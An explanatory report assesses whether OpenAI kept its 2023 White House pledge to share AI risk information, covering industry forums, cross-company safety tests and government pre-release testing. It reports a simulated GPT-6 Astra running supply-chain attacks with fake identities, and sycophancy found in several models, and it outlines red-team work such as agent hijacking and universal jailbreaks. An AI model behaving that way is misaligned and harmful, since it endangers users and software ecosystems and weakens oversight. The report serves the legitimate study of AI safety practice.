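# Whether OpenAI kept its 2023 White House commitment to share information on AI risks

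## What OpenAI promised, and how outside reviewers have graded it

On 21 July 2023, OpenAI and six other American AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about how they would develop and release their systems. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models (have people attack them to find faults), to work toward sharing information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, give users ways to recognize AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on each major model, research social harms, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. The commitments set no penalty for companies that break them. In the preamble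 to the full text, *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), the Biden administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

The second of the eight commitments is to share information on AI risks. Sharing matters because each company sees only the abuse on its own systems, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent) may well work on a rival's model too. Governments see even less, since before a model's release they depend largely on what the developer tells them. Whether OpenAI kept this commitment depends on its wording, which is looser than the announcement suggested.

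### What the words require

OpenAI posted the full text on its website, which confirms the wording it accepted. The commitment consists of a one-line heading and a four-sentence paragraph.

In the heading, the companies commit to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on trust and safety risks (the industry's term for abuse of a service, such as fraud or child exploitation), dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards. "Work toward" only requires effort, so a company that tried in good faith to set up such sharing, but failed because its rivals would not take part, would have kept the commitment. There is no deadline, no minimum amount of sharing, and no list of events that a company must report.

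The firmest commitment is in the next paragraph, where the companies "commit to establish or join a forum or mechanism". Anyone can check whether a company has done that. But the forum's purpose is to develop and adopt shared standards and best practices for the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models), such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards agency. A company could therefore meet this commitment through a body that writes testing guidelines but never passes on a warning.

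The companies first mention risk information in the next sentence. They say the forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information on new capabilities and emerging threats, and can help set up technical working groups, but they do not promise that it will. They then say that they "will engage closely" with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate", which leaves them to decide how much engagement is appropriate.

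It would be too generous to read the commitment like a contract, which would require OpenAI only to belong to a standards body and make some effort at the rest. The goal in the commitment's heading is to share information about risks, capabilities and circumvention of safeguards, and the heading doesn't mention standards. If a company joined a forum but three years later had shared nothing of substance through it or any other channel, it could hardly claim to have worked toward that goal.

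Two general clauses at the top of the document limit the commitments, but only one applies to the promise to share information. The other, the scope clause, limits commitments that "mention particular models" to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of mid-2023. The document lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The commitments on red-teaming, model weights and public reporting all refer to models within scope. The information-sharing commitment mentions no model, so OpenAI could not justify withholding information about a jailbreak or a fraud campaign by saying that it involved an old or weak model.

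The duration clause does apply. The companies "intend" the commitments to stay in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The document doesn't specify a jurisdiction or who decides when that has happened. Its preamble mentions executive action and bipartisan legislation, so the clause most naturally refers to federal rules, though a company could argue that a state or European law on AI incidents would suffice. A change of president does not by itself end the promise. President Biden's executive order on AI did not survive the change of administration, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the voluntary commitments did.

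The companies that joined in September 2023, including Nvidia and IBM, accepted a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. It requires sharing through the forum to be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". The July text, which OpenAI accepted, has no such qualifier, only a general line that the commitments are consistent with existing law. A confidentiality clause in a contract is therefore a weaker excuse for OpenAI than for Nvidia or IBM.

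Most of the public saw the promise in a White House fact sheet whose title is nearly identical to the document's. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) says the companies "commit to sharing information" with one another, with governments, and with academics and civil society groups. The document commits them only to work toward sharing information and to engage with academics and civil society. The fact sheet is narrower on one point, since it leaves out dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's page links to the fact sheet but reproduces the document, so the document is the fairer standard for OpenAI's conduct. The difference matters because one of the two main outside gradings used the fact sheet.

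### Four tests

Four questions follow from the text, and OpenAI's record looks different under each.

| Test | Basis in the commitment | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Forum: has OpenAI set up or joined one? | "Establish or join a forum or mechanism" | Firm |
| Companies: does OpenAI pass risk information to other AI companies? | The heading; the forum "can facilitate" it | Effort |
| Governments: does OpenAI pass risk information to governments? | The heading; engagement "as appropriate" | Effort, with wide discretion |
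| Verification: can outsiders confirm any of this? | None | No promise |

The verification test matters because readers who cannot confirm that information was shared have to take OpenAI's word for it, which limits how firm a verdict on the company and government tests can be. OpenAI never promised to pass this test, however. Of the eight commitments, only the sixth, on public reporting, obliges the companies to publish what they have done. Some secrecy is also appropriate, since a warning about a new way to get weapons advice out of a chatbot should not go on a website.

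### OpenAI's own account

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, began asking companies what they had done about the 2023 commitments and a separate accord on elections, and invited them to answer commitment by commitment. OpenAI made its case item by item in an email on 16 January 2025, which appears among the company replies to the Brennan Center (2025).

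Under the information-sharing commitment OpenAI began with the Frontier Model Forum, the non-profit industry body that it founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in July 2023. It went on to four international gatherings: the UK's AI Safety Summit, the Munich Security Conference, the AI Seoul Summit and the United Nations General Assembly. It ended with its agreements with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test AI models, to which it had given early access to a research version of its o1 model. (The US institute has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since June 2025.)

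Access to an unreleased model is the best evidence on the list, because it gives a government something it could not get elsewhere. The gatherings are weak evidence. At the General Assembly, for example, OpenAI's leaders hosted a day of demonstrations, panel discussions and receptions. On the Forum, OpenAI mentioned the launch, the appointment of an executive director and a paper on red-teaming meant for "a wider audience". A public paper is useful, but OpenAI gave no example of one company warning another.

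The same email has more relevant material under other commitments. OpenAI listed its threat reports, which are public accounts of users it has banned for malicious activity, under the eighth commitment, on society's greatest challenges. It also said there that it had shared threat intelligence with government, civil society and industry. Under the fourth commitment, on outside reporting of flaws, it described a working group it had started inside the Forum. The group was to create a way for AI developers to confidentially tell each other about dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and with traits such as self-replication and deception. This mechanism closely matches the heading of the information-sharing commitment, but OpenAI was still describing it in the future tense in January 2025.

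It is unclear why OpenAI sorted its evidence this way. The categories overlap, and Google's reply to the same request suggests that companies did not agree on which evidence belonged under which commitment. Google's list for the information-sharing commitment included a federal research-computing pilot, guidance on releasing models, a safety benchmark and a public contest to find prompts that produce harmful images. Only the Seoul summit appears on both companies' lists, and Google did not mention the Forum in its answer on information sharing.

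### MIT Technology Review's verdict

For the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review published *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (Heikkila, 2024). Heikkila asked the seven original companies what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. The article quotes each commitment from the White House fact sheet and gives the signatories a joint verdict on it. The verdict on information sharing was "More work is needed."

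The main criticism came from Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who studies the transparency of AI companies. He doubted that working through non-profits the companies had funded was in the spirit of the commitments. But he also said the Forum could give competitors a way to share safety information, which they do not normally do. Even if the public learned nothing, the companies might at least work out together how to reduce the risks.

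The doubt is stronger when the Forum is judged against the fact sheet than against the document. A club of AI developers would be a poor way to keep a promise to share information with academics and civil society, but in the document the companies agreed to "establish or join" a forum, and nothing there rules out one that they pay for and run. Bommasani's defence of the Forum concerns what the company test covers, but he was expressing a hope about what the Forum might do, and in July 2024 he had no record of the Forum doing it.

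A second anniversary review, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, reached a similar conclusion. In it, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI developers' safety work, said that most companies technically met most of the commitments but often carried them out weakly. His examples were red-teaming and bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws. He said the wording on bounties was so vague that even a scheme that excluded many problems with the models "arguably complies". The information-sharing commitment is at least as vague, so a company could technically comply with it while sharing little of substance.

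### The scores of Wang and colleagues

OpenAI received full marks for information sharing in the most detailed assessment. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators and scored 16 companies on each. They counted only public evidence gathered by 31 December 2024 and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. OpenAI came first overall, with 25 of 30 points. Four of the indicators concern information sharing. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to pass all four; the average score on these four was 53%.

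| Indicator | Companies passing, of 16 | Why OpenAI passed |
|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 | It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which facilitates sharing |
| Shares information with government | 2 | It gives the US AI Safety Institute new models before and after release |
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism | 16 | It belongs to the Forum and to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
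| The forum shares information on risks | 7 | The Forum shares such information |

All 16 companies passed the forum indicator because they belong to the Consortium, a group that NIST set up. The other three indicators are strict as written. Information that a company shares with others must be non-public, must concern risks, capabilities or attempts to get around safeguards, and must be shared primarily for safety, which excludes commercial partnerships. A company must share information with government on its own initiative through a lasting channel, so Senate testimony does not count. A forum that shares risk information must restrict who may join and what members may do with what they learn. Meta argued that it had met the commitment by publishing material about its models, but it received no credit for that.

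In practice the reviewers were more lenient. They based three of OpenAI's four points on its membership of the Forum, and they did not identify a particular risk or jailbreak that OpenAI told anyone about for any of the four. The government point has stronger support, because it rests on a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement to cooperate that is not legally binding, which allows the institute to examine OpenAI's models directly. The company-sharing point was easy to earn. Salesforce received it for belonging to the AI Alliance, another industry group. The count of nine is also uncertain, because the reviewers give Scale AI the point in their table of scores but deny it in their written explanation.

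Wang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They awarded points for meeting what they considered a minimum standard of public accountability, even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. A zero means only that they found no adequate public evidence, since a company may share a great deal in private. Similarly, OpenAI's four points show that channels for sharing information exist and that OpenAI takes part in them, but are much weaker evidence of what OpenAI has shared through them.

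The scoring also involved a good deal of judgement. Two members of the team scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, before the whole team settled the rest. Random scoring would have produced agreement on about half. The 75.6% figure covers the whole rubric, and there is no separate figure for information sharing. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguous wording of the commitments as a main cause of disagreement. Reviewers can also differ on facts. Transformer reported in 2024 that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point because, on their reading of a 2023 OpenAI document, the bounty included them.

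### Why the grades differ

"More work is needed" and four out of four are compatible findings. Heikkila assessed the progress of seven companies as a group on the fact sheet's promise of sharing, using their replies and expert comment. Wang and colleagues checked each company separately, testing whether public evidence met a minimum for phrases from the document. One company can pass every minimum while the group still needs more work. The two gradings are not fully independent, because Bommasani, the critic in Heikkila's review, co-wrote the Wang paper.

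In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies on their safety practices, gave OpenAI a B- for information sharing. That grade falls between the earlier ones, and is level with Google DeepMind's and behind Anthropic's B+. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, used ten indicators of its own and was not grading the 2023 promise.

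Timing also explains part of the gap. MIT Technology Review published its verdict on 22 July 2024, before OpenAI reached its agreement with the US AI Safety Institute at the end of August. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI its government point because of that agreement. If they had stopped collecting evidence on 22 July, OpenAI would have scored three out of four.

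## Sharing with other AI companies

OpenAI and three competitors launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House announcement. This fulfilled OpenAI's commitment to establish or join a forum. Whether it has also kept its commitment to share information with other companies depends on what the forum's members have told each other since.

### Twenty months to an agreement

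The founders gave the Forum a mandate close to the heading of the information-sharing commitment. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), lists three areas of work for the coming year, one of which was to "establish trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information on AI safety and risks among companies, governments and others. The founders based this on responsible disclosure in cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

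In October 2023 the four companies said they were developing a process for sharing information about vulnerabilities, potentially dangerous capabilities and measures to reduce them. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), some members had already discovered capabilities relevant to national security. The companies still had no mechanism for sharing this information in January 2025, when OpenAI wrote to the Brennan Center.

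The Forum announced an agreement on 28 March 2025, twenty months after its launch. All its members had signed it, including Amazon and Meta, which had joined the Forum in May 2024.

### Why rivals needed lawyers first

The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. One obstacle was antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. Sharing jailbreaks is very different from fixing prices, but a discussion of a dangerous capability can easily turn to delaying a release. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that a joint delay could resemble a restraint on output, which courts may condemn without weighing its benefits. Companies can ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Department of Justice for an opinion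 in advance, but the answer often takes months.

The legal position became less clear while the Forum's lawyers were at work. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000. They did not open an inquiry into new guidance until February 2026, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. The White House's endorsement of the companies' promise evidently did not ease antitrust worries enough, although Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* had suggested in 2023 that it might ease them.

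Cybersecurity companies had the same problem a decade earlier. The two agencies stated in 2014 that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and Congress passed a law protecting such sharing the following year. That law does not cover the risks AI models themselves create. A bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026 would similarly protect AI companies that share information about, for example, weapons risks or the loss of human oversight.

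Confidentiality was the other obstacle. A competitor can learn something about how OpenAI's safeguards work from a prompt that defeats them. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) says that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or a competitive disadvantage. The agreement therefore limits recipients to nine uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a company may use a jailbreak shared by a rival to test and strengthen its own model, but not for general product development.

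These obstacles reasonably excuse a slow start, especially as OpenAI had promised effort and set no date. But the Forum found terms that all six companies could sign without any change in the law, so the obstacles are a weaker excuse for sharing little now. Antitrust may not be the whole explanation, as Just Security concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Its authors helped to shape the bill, which gives them an interest in the legal explanation.

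### What the agreement covers

The Forum has not published the agreement, but its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, describes the terms. Members may share three kinds of information.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | A jailbreak |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it | Technical traces that identify a likely attacker |
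| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with developing a biological weapon |

The agreement is voluntary, so a member that discovers a serious jailbreak does not have to share it. Only members can take part. The Forum also deliberately limited the agreement to major risks to national security and public safety, mainly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

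That scope fits two of the three subjects in the heading of the 2023 commitment, dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards, but fits the third, trust and safety risks, much less well. Under the agreement, a "threat" is a threat to a model, so the use of ChatGPT to defraud pensioners would be covered only if it also involved, say, a new jailbreak. The Forum argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams who can act on the information, and that other channels exist for more general AI risks. The narrow scope is sensible for an exchange, but it means the agreement alone cannot fulfil the whole commitment.

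### What the members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum first reported results in its February 2026 *Progress Update*. The update said that members had shared the information the agreement covers, and mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, meaning questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask.

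The Forum's update is better evidence than anything OpenAI gave the Brennan Center a year earlier, because it describes material that companies exchanged. But the Forum did not say how many exchanges took place or which companies contributed or received anything. The update could have been worded the same way if one company had supplied nearly all the jailbreaks and OpenAI none. A yearly count of what each member contributed and received would settle whether OpenAI took part, and would be of little use to an attacker.

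The May 2026 brief went slightly further, saying that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any. In June the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) states that all six members were party to the voluntary agreement. That confirms OpenAI's formal participation, but its contribution remains unknown. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. All of these accounts come from the Forum, which is funded by its members and has an interest in showing that its channel works.

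The Forum has moved slowly on its plans to expand information-sharing. In February it planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to set up more channels with governments where needed. In May it was still "working to expand" to other developers and "explore" sharing with governments.

### A score that came before the agreement

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for sharing with other companies because it was a member of the Forum. Their evidence ends almost three months before the Forum announced the agreement, when the Forum was still working out the terms on which its members could share.

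The Forum's account later gave the score some support. When the Forum announced the agreement, it said it had already tried briefings on its members' publications and had helped notify researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's threat reports. This is the most specific evidence that OpenAI's risk information reached competitors through the Forum. It concerns the abuse of AI services, which the agreement largely leaves out.

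This is still weak support for a point awarded on 2024 evidence. The Forum did not date the briefings, so they may have taken place in early 2025. They also drew on material written for publication, whereas the scoring criterion required non-public information. Advance warning of a report would have met that criterion and given rivals time to look for the same users, but the Forum did not say whether its notices went out before or after publication. OpenAI's point was therefore premature. The 2026 update makes the point easier to defend if OpenAI was among the members that contributed.

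### Testing each other's models

Outsiders can examine one exchange in detail. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared them with four of its own. Each company relaxed some safeguards around its models so the other could run its tests.

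OpenAI found that the Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario they matched o3 after the testers allowed for errors by the automatic grader. In one failure, Opus 4 had been instructed to protect a password. Its reasoning noted that the user was trying to extract the password and that it should not reveal it, but its answer included the password anyway. The Claude models did better at following a developer's instructions when a user made a conflicting request. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and got more wrong.

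Anthropic also tested OpenAI's models and shared its findings. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved much like its own models, but it was concerned about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It also found some sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them, in every model it tested except o3.

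This is the strongest evidence for the company test, because OpenAI gave Anthropic, a competitor, specific findings about weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards. It also let Anthropic look for weaknesses in OpenAI's models and publish them. But the exercise covered only models already in public use, so neither company got early warning of what the other was about to release. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time it published on 27 August. It said that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, which suggests that OpenAI learned little from them that it did not already suspect. OpenAI also cautioned that the tests were deliberately difficult and did not represent how the models behave in ordinary use.

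The companies were in a commercial dispute at the time. On 1 August Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API, which lets other software use the model. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reported that OpenAI engineers had broken Anthropic's terms by using its coding tool to test GPT-5. OpenAI said that such access was for standard benchmarking and safety improvements. OpenAI had also run its safety tests on Claude through the public API, so it used the same kind of access for safety research and for research on a competitor's product.

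### Sharing about copied models

In 2026, adversarial distillation gave the companies a more commercial reason to share information. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The industry calls it "adversarial" when someone does it to another developer's model without permission. For example, they might send the model many hard science problems, ask it to write out its reasoning, and train a new model on the answers.

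On 6 April 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying by Chinese competitors (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026). Meserole's testimony two months later partly confirmed this but suggested that the cooperation was limited. Just Security quotes him as saying that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it.

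The safety argument for this sharing is that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the example of coding, where a copied model may retain the skills needed for cyberattacks but little of the training that taught the original to refuse. If the copier releases the model for anyone to download, the original developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. The companies would need to pool their evidence to detect copying, since a copier can spread its requests across several services, and each request may look like ordinary use.

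The commercial argument is equally clear. The reported target was copying that breaks the companies' terms of service, and a copy can compete with the original at a fraction of the development cost. Meserole testified that distillation had helped shrink the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, noted that people largely accept distillation by researchers who are not trying to build commercial competitors. If safety were the only concern, whether a copy had adequate safeguards would matter much more than whether it competed with the original. Companies that keep their models closed also stand to gain from suspicion of freely downloadable ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports warnings from critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, that safety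 rules could entrench the largest companies.

The sharing serves both purposes, and it counts towards the commitment because copying can remove safeguards. But it is weak evidence of good faith, since OpenAI would have had reason to share even if it had promised the White House nothing. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is stronger evidence of good faith, because it helps the rival and may expose a weakness in OpenAI's own product.

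### Who is still outside

The Forum's membership has not changed since Amazon and Meta joined. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a list that runs to the end of July 2026, records no new members after them and no revision of the sharing agreement. A warning that OpenAI sends through the Forum therefore reaches five companies. Ten of the other fifteen signatories of the White House commitments are not members, including Inflection, which signed on the same day as OpenAI. SpaceXAI, a major developer that never signed, and every startup are also outside the Forum. Some of these companies may not qualify, because the Forum admits only developers of frontier models, but jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities can affect their products too.

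OpenAI may soon belong to a second body. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic planned to create a standards organization without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for reporting safety incidents, testing models before release and certifying outside auditors. The Forum's agreement does not require members to share information, so the new body would add most if it could require reports. The companies have not yet said what powers it would have.

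## Sharing with governments

The Frontier Model Forum was still exploring ways to share with governments in May 2026, so this test depends on what OpenAI has given governments directly. A signed agreement shows only that officials may receive something, so it does not by itself count as sharing. Access to a model goes further, because officials can find out for themselves what the model can do. OpenAI could also volunteer what it already knows, for example by warning officials about a dangerous ability its staff have discovered. Such a warning would best fit the heading of the 2023 commitment, but nearly all the public evidence is about access.

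### The agreement of August 2024

On 29 August 2024, thirteen months after the promise, the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and each company would also research how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute, working closely with its British counterpart, planned to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI.

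OpenAI had reached a similar deal with the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, now the AI Security Institute) that June, according to *OpenAI Open to Federal Safety Testing*. Britain had already reached a testing agreement at its November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. UK AISI later said that the leading companies, as a group, had shown "real engagement" with its pre-deployment testing.

Part of the American delay was not OpenAI's fault, because the US institute did not exist when the company made its promise. The memorandum's terms are a bigger weakness than the delay. NIST's published description of them does not define a "major" model or state how long before release the testers should receive it. The described terms do not oblige OpenAI to fix what the testers find or to report dangers that its own staff discover. OpenAI could also withhold a model without penalty, because the memorandum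 is not legally binding. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI its government-sharing point for this agreement, but what OpenAI handed over under it is better evidence of whether the company kept its commitment.

### The joint test of o1

On 5 December 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Both institutes had tested a version of it beforehand and given OpenAI their findings. They published the results on 18 December in a technical report and a shorter overview, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. OpenAI mentioned the tests but not the results in o1's system card, the safety report that accompanies the model.

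The institutes ran separate tests of hacking, biology, and software and AI development. They compared o1 with four models already on the market: OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In many of the tests, o1 worked as an agent, acting on a computer instead of only answering questions. The testers' software sent o1 a task, then ran each of its commands on an isolated machine and returned the output until o1 finished the task or ran out of steps.

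For the American hacking test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) used 40 challenges from public competitions, in which players break into a system to find a hidden string of text. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The British test used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, which made it less likely that a model had seen the answers in training. Experts rated each challenge by the skill it required.

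| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, public competition challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

The institutes concluded that o1 performed about as well, for the most part, as models already available to the public. Its one notable lead was in the American hacking test, where it solved 18 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. Three of the 18, all in cryptography, had not been solved by any other model. The lead is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about eight percentage points. The British apprentice-level figures are based on only 13 tasks. One summary line of the technical report also gives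 o1's score on these tasks as 46%, while the detailed results and the overview give 36%.

In biology, the US institute found that o1 answered multiple-choice research questions about as well as the best comparison models. With access to bioinformatics software, o1 did better, particularly on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI withheld its biology findings, so the two governments learned more about o1 than they published.

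The institutes acknowledged that the version of o1 they tested had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, and that it lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. They had the model for a "limited period", but the overview does not give the number of days. UK AISI said it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time available. Both institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether o1 was safe to release.

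The test of o1 is good evidence that OpenAI kept its 2023 commitment to share information on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI let two governments examine the model before its release, and specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies helped the US institute assess it. The test is much weaker evidence that OpenAI shared information on safeguard circumvention, because the institutes measured what o1 could do and not how well its safeguards held. The overview also doesn't mention any change OpenAI made to o1 as a result.

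### Flaws found and fixed in 2025

Governments examined OpenAI's safeguards much more closely the following year. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects, one with each.

The American project concerned ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used this method to control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, but early access had not exposed them before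 release.

UK AISI had more time, testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. It also let them read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger, and switched off the system that would normally ban their accounts.

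The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests instead of just one. They wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its product settings, its policy enforcement and the training of its automated filters. According to OpenAI, UK AISI believed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

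OpenAI's collaboration with CAISI and UK AISI is the strongest evidence that it shared information with a government. The information concerned attempts to circumvent safeguards, a subject named in the 2023 commitment, and included unpublished material that OpenAI already held. The detailed account is OpenAI's own, but both governments support its outline. NIST credited CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements" at OpenAI and Anthropic, and UK AISI confirmed the collaboration. Both referred readers to the companies' posts for details. OpenAI gave the testers what they needed to attack particular products, which is narrower than a general practice of warning officials.

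### More tests, fewer details in 2026

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from across government could take part, and the agreements allowed tests in classified settings. NIST did not break down the total by company, so it is impossible to tell how many of the models came from OpenAI.

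OpenAI's system cards describe some of the government testing of its models. The GPT-5.5 system card, from April 2026, lists CAISI evaluations of the model's biological and hacking capabilities and a UK AISI evaluation of its hacking capabilities. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on UK AISI's tests of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and monitorability (whether people can detect misbehaviour by watching the model work).

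One British result on GPT-6 Astra was much more alarming than anything in the o1 report. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model had created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects, whose code other programs reuse. The attacks touched no real systems. Because OpenAI had given UK AISI access, a government could observe this behaviour directly, rather than relying on OpenAI's description.

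The public knows less about GPT-5.6. OpenAI opened the model to a limited group on 26 June (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026) and released it generally on 9 July. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the US government worked closely with OpenAI before the July release, but does not describe what officials tested, how long they had or what they found.

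Other releases have no comparable government report. OpenAI had already released GPT-4o when it signed the American agreement, and it released o1-preview two weeks later. The institutes' o1 report uses both mainly for comparison. CAISI does not publish all its work, so it may have tested some of these releases anyway. Without reports, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has given the government every major model, as the 2024 announcement implied it would.

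### How voluntary the sharing was

For about fifteen months, OpenAI's promise overlapped with a legal duty. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training activities, the security of their model weights and the results of their red-teaming. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It initially applied to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

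Unlike the 2024 memorandum as NIST described it, the order's reporting duty covered what a company already knew. Because the law required these reports, anything OpenAI reported under the order is little evidence of whether it would have volunteered the same information. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the AI policy database AGORA lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

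OpenAI kept working with both governments after the revocation. Its most detailed cooperation, on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, took place when no federal reporting duty applied, so it is better evidence of good faith than anything OpenAI did while the order was in force.

The parties have since renegotiated the American agreement. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST said the changes reflected the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. It also said CAISI's agreements "support information-sharing", but did not list what OpenAI must now share.

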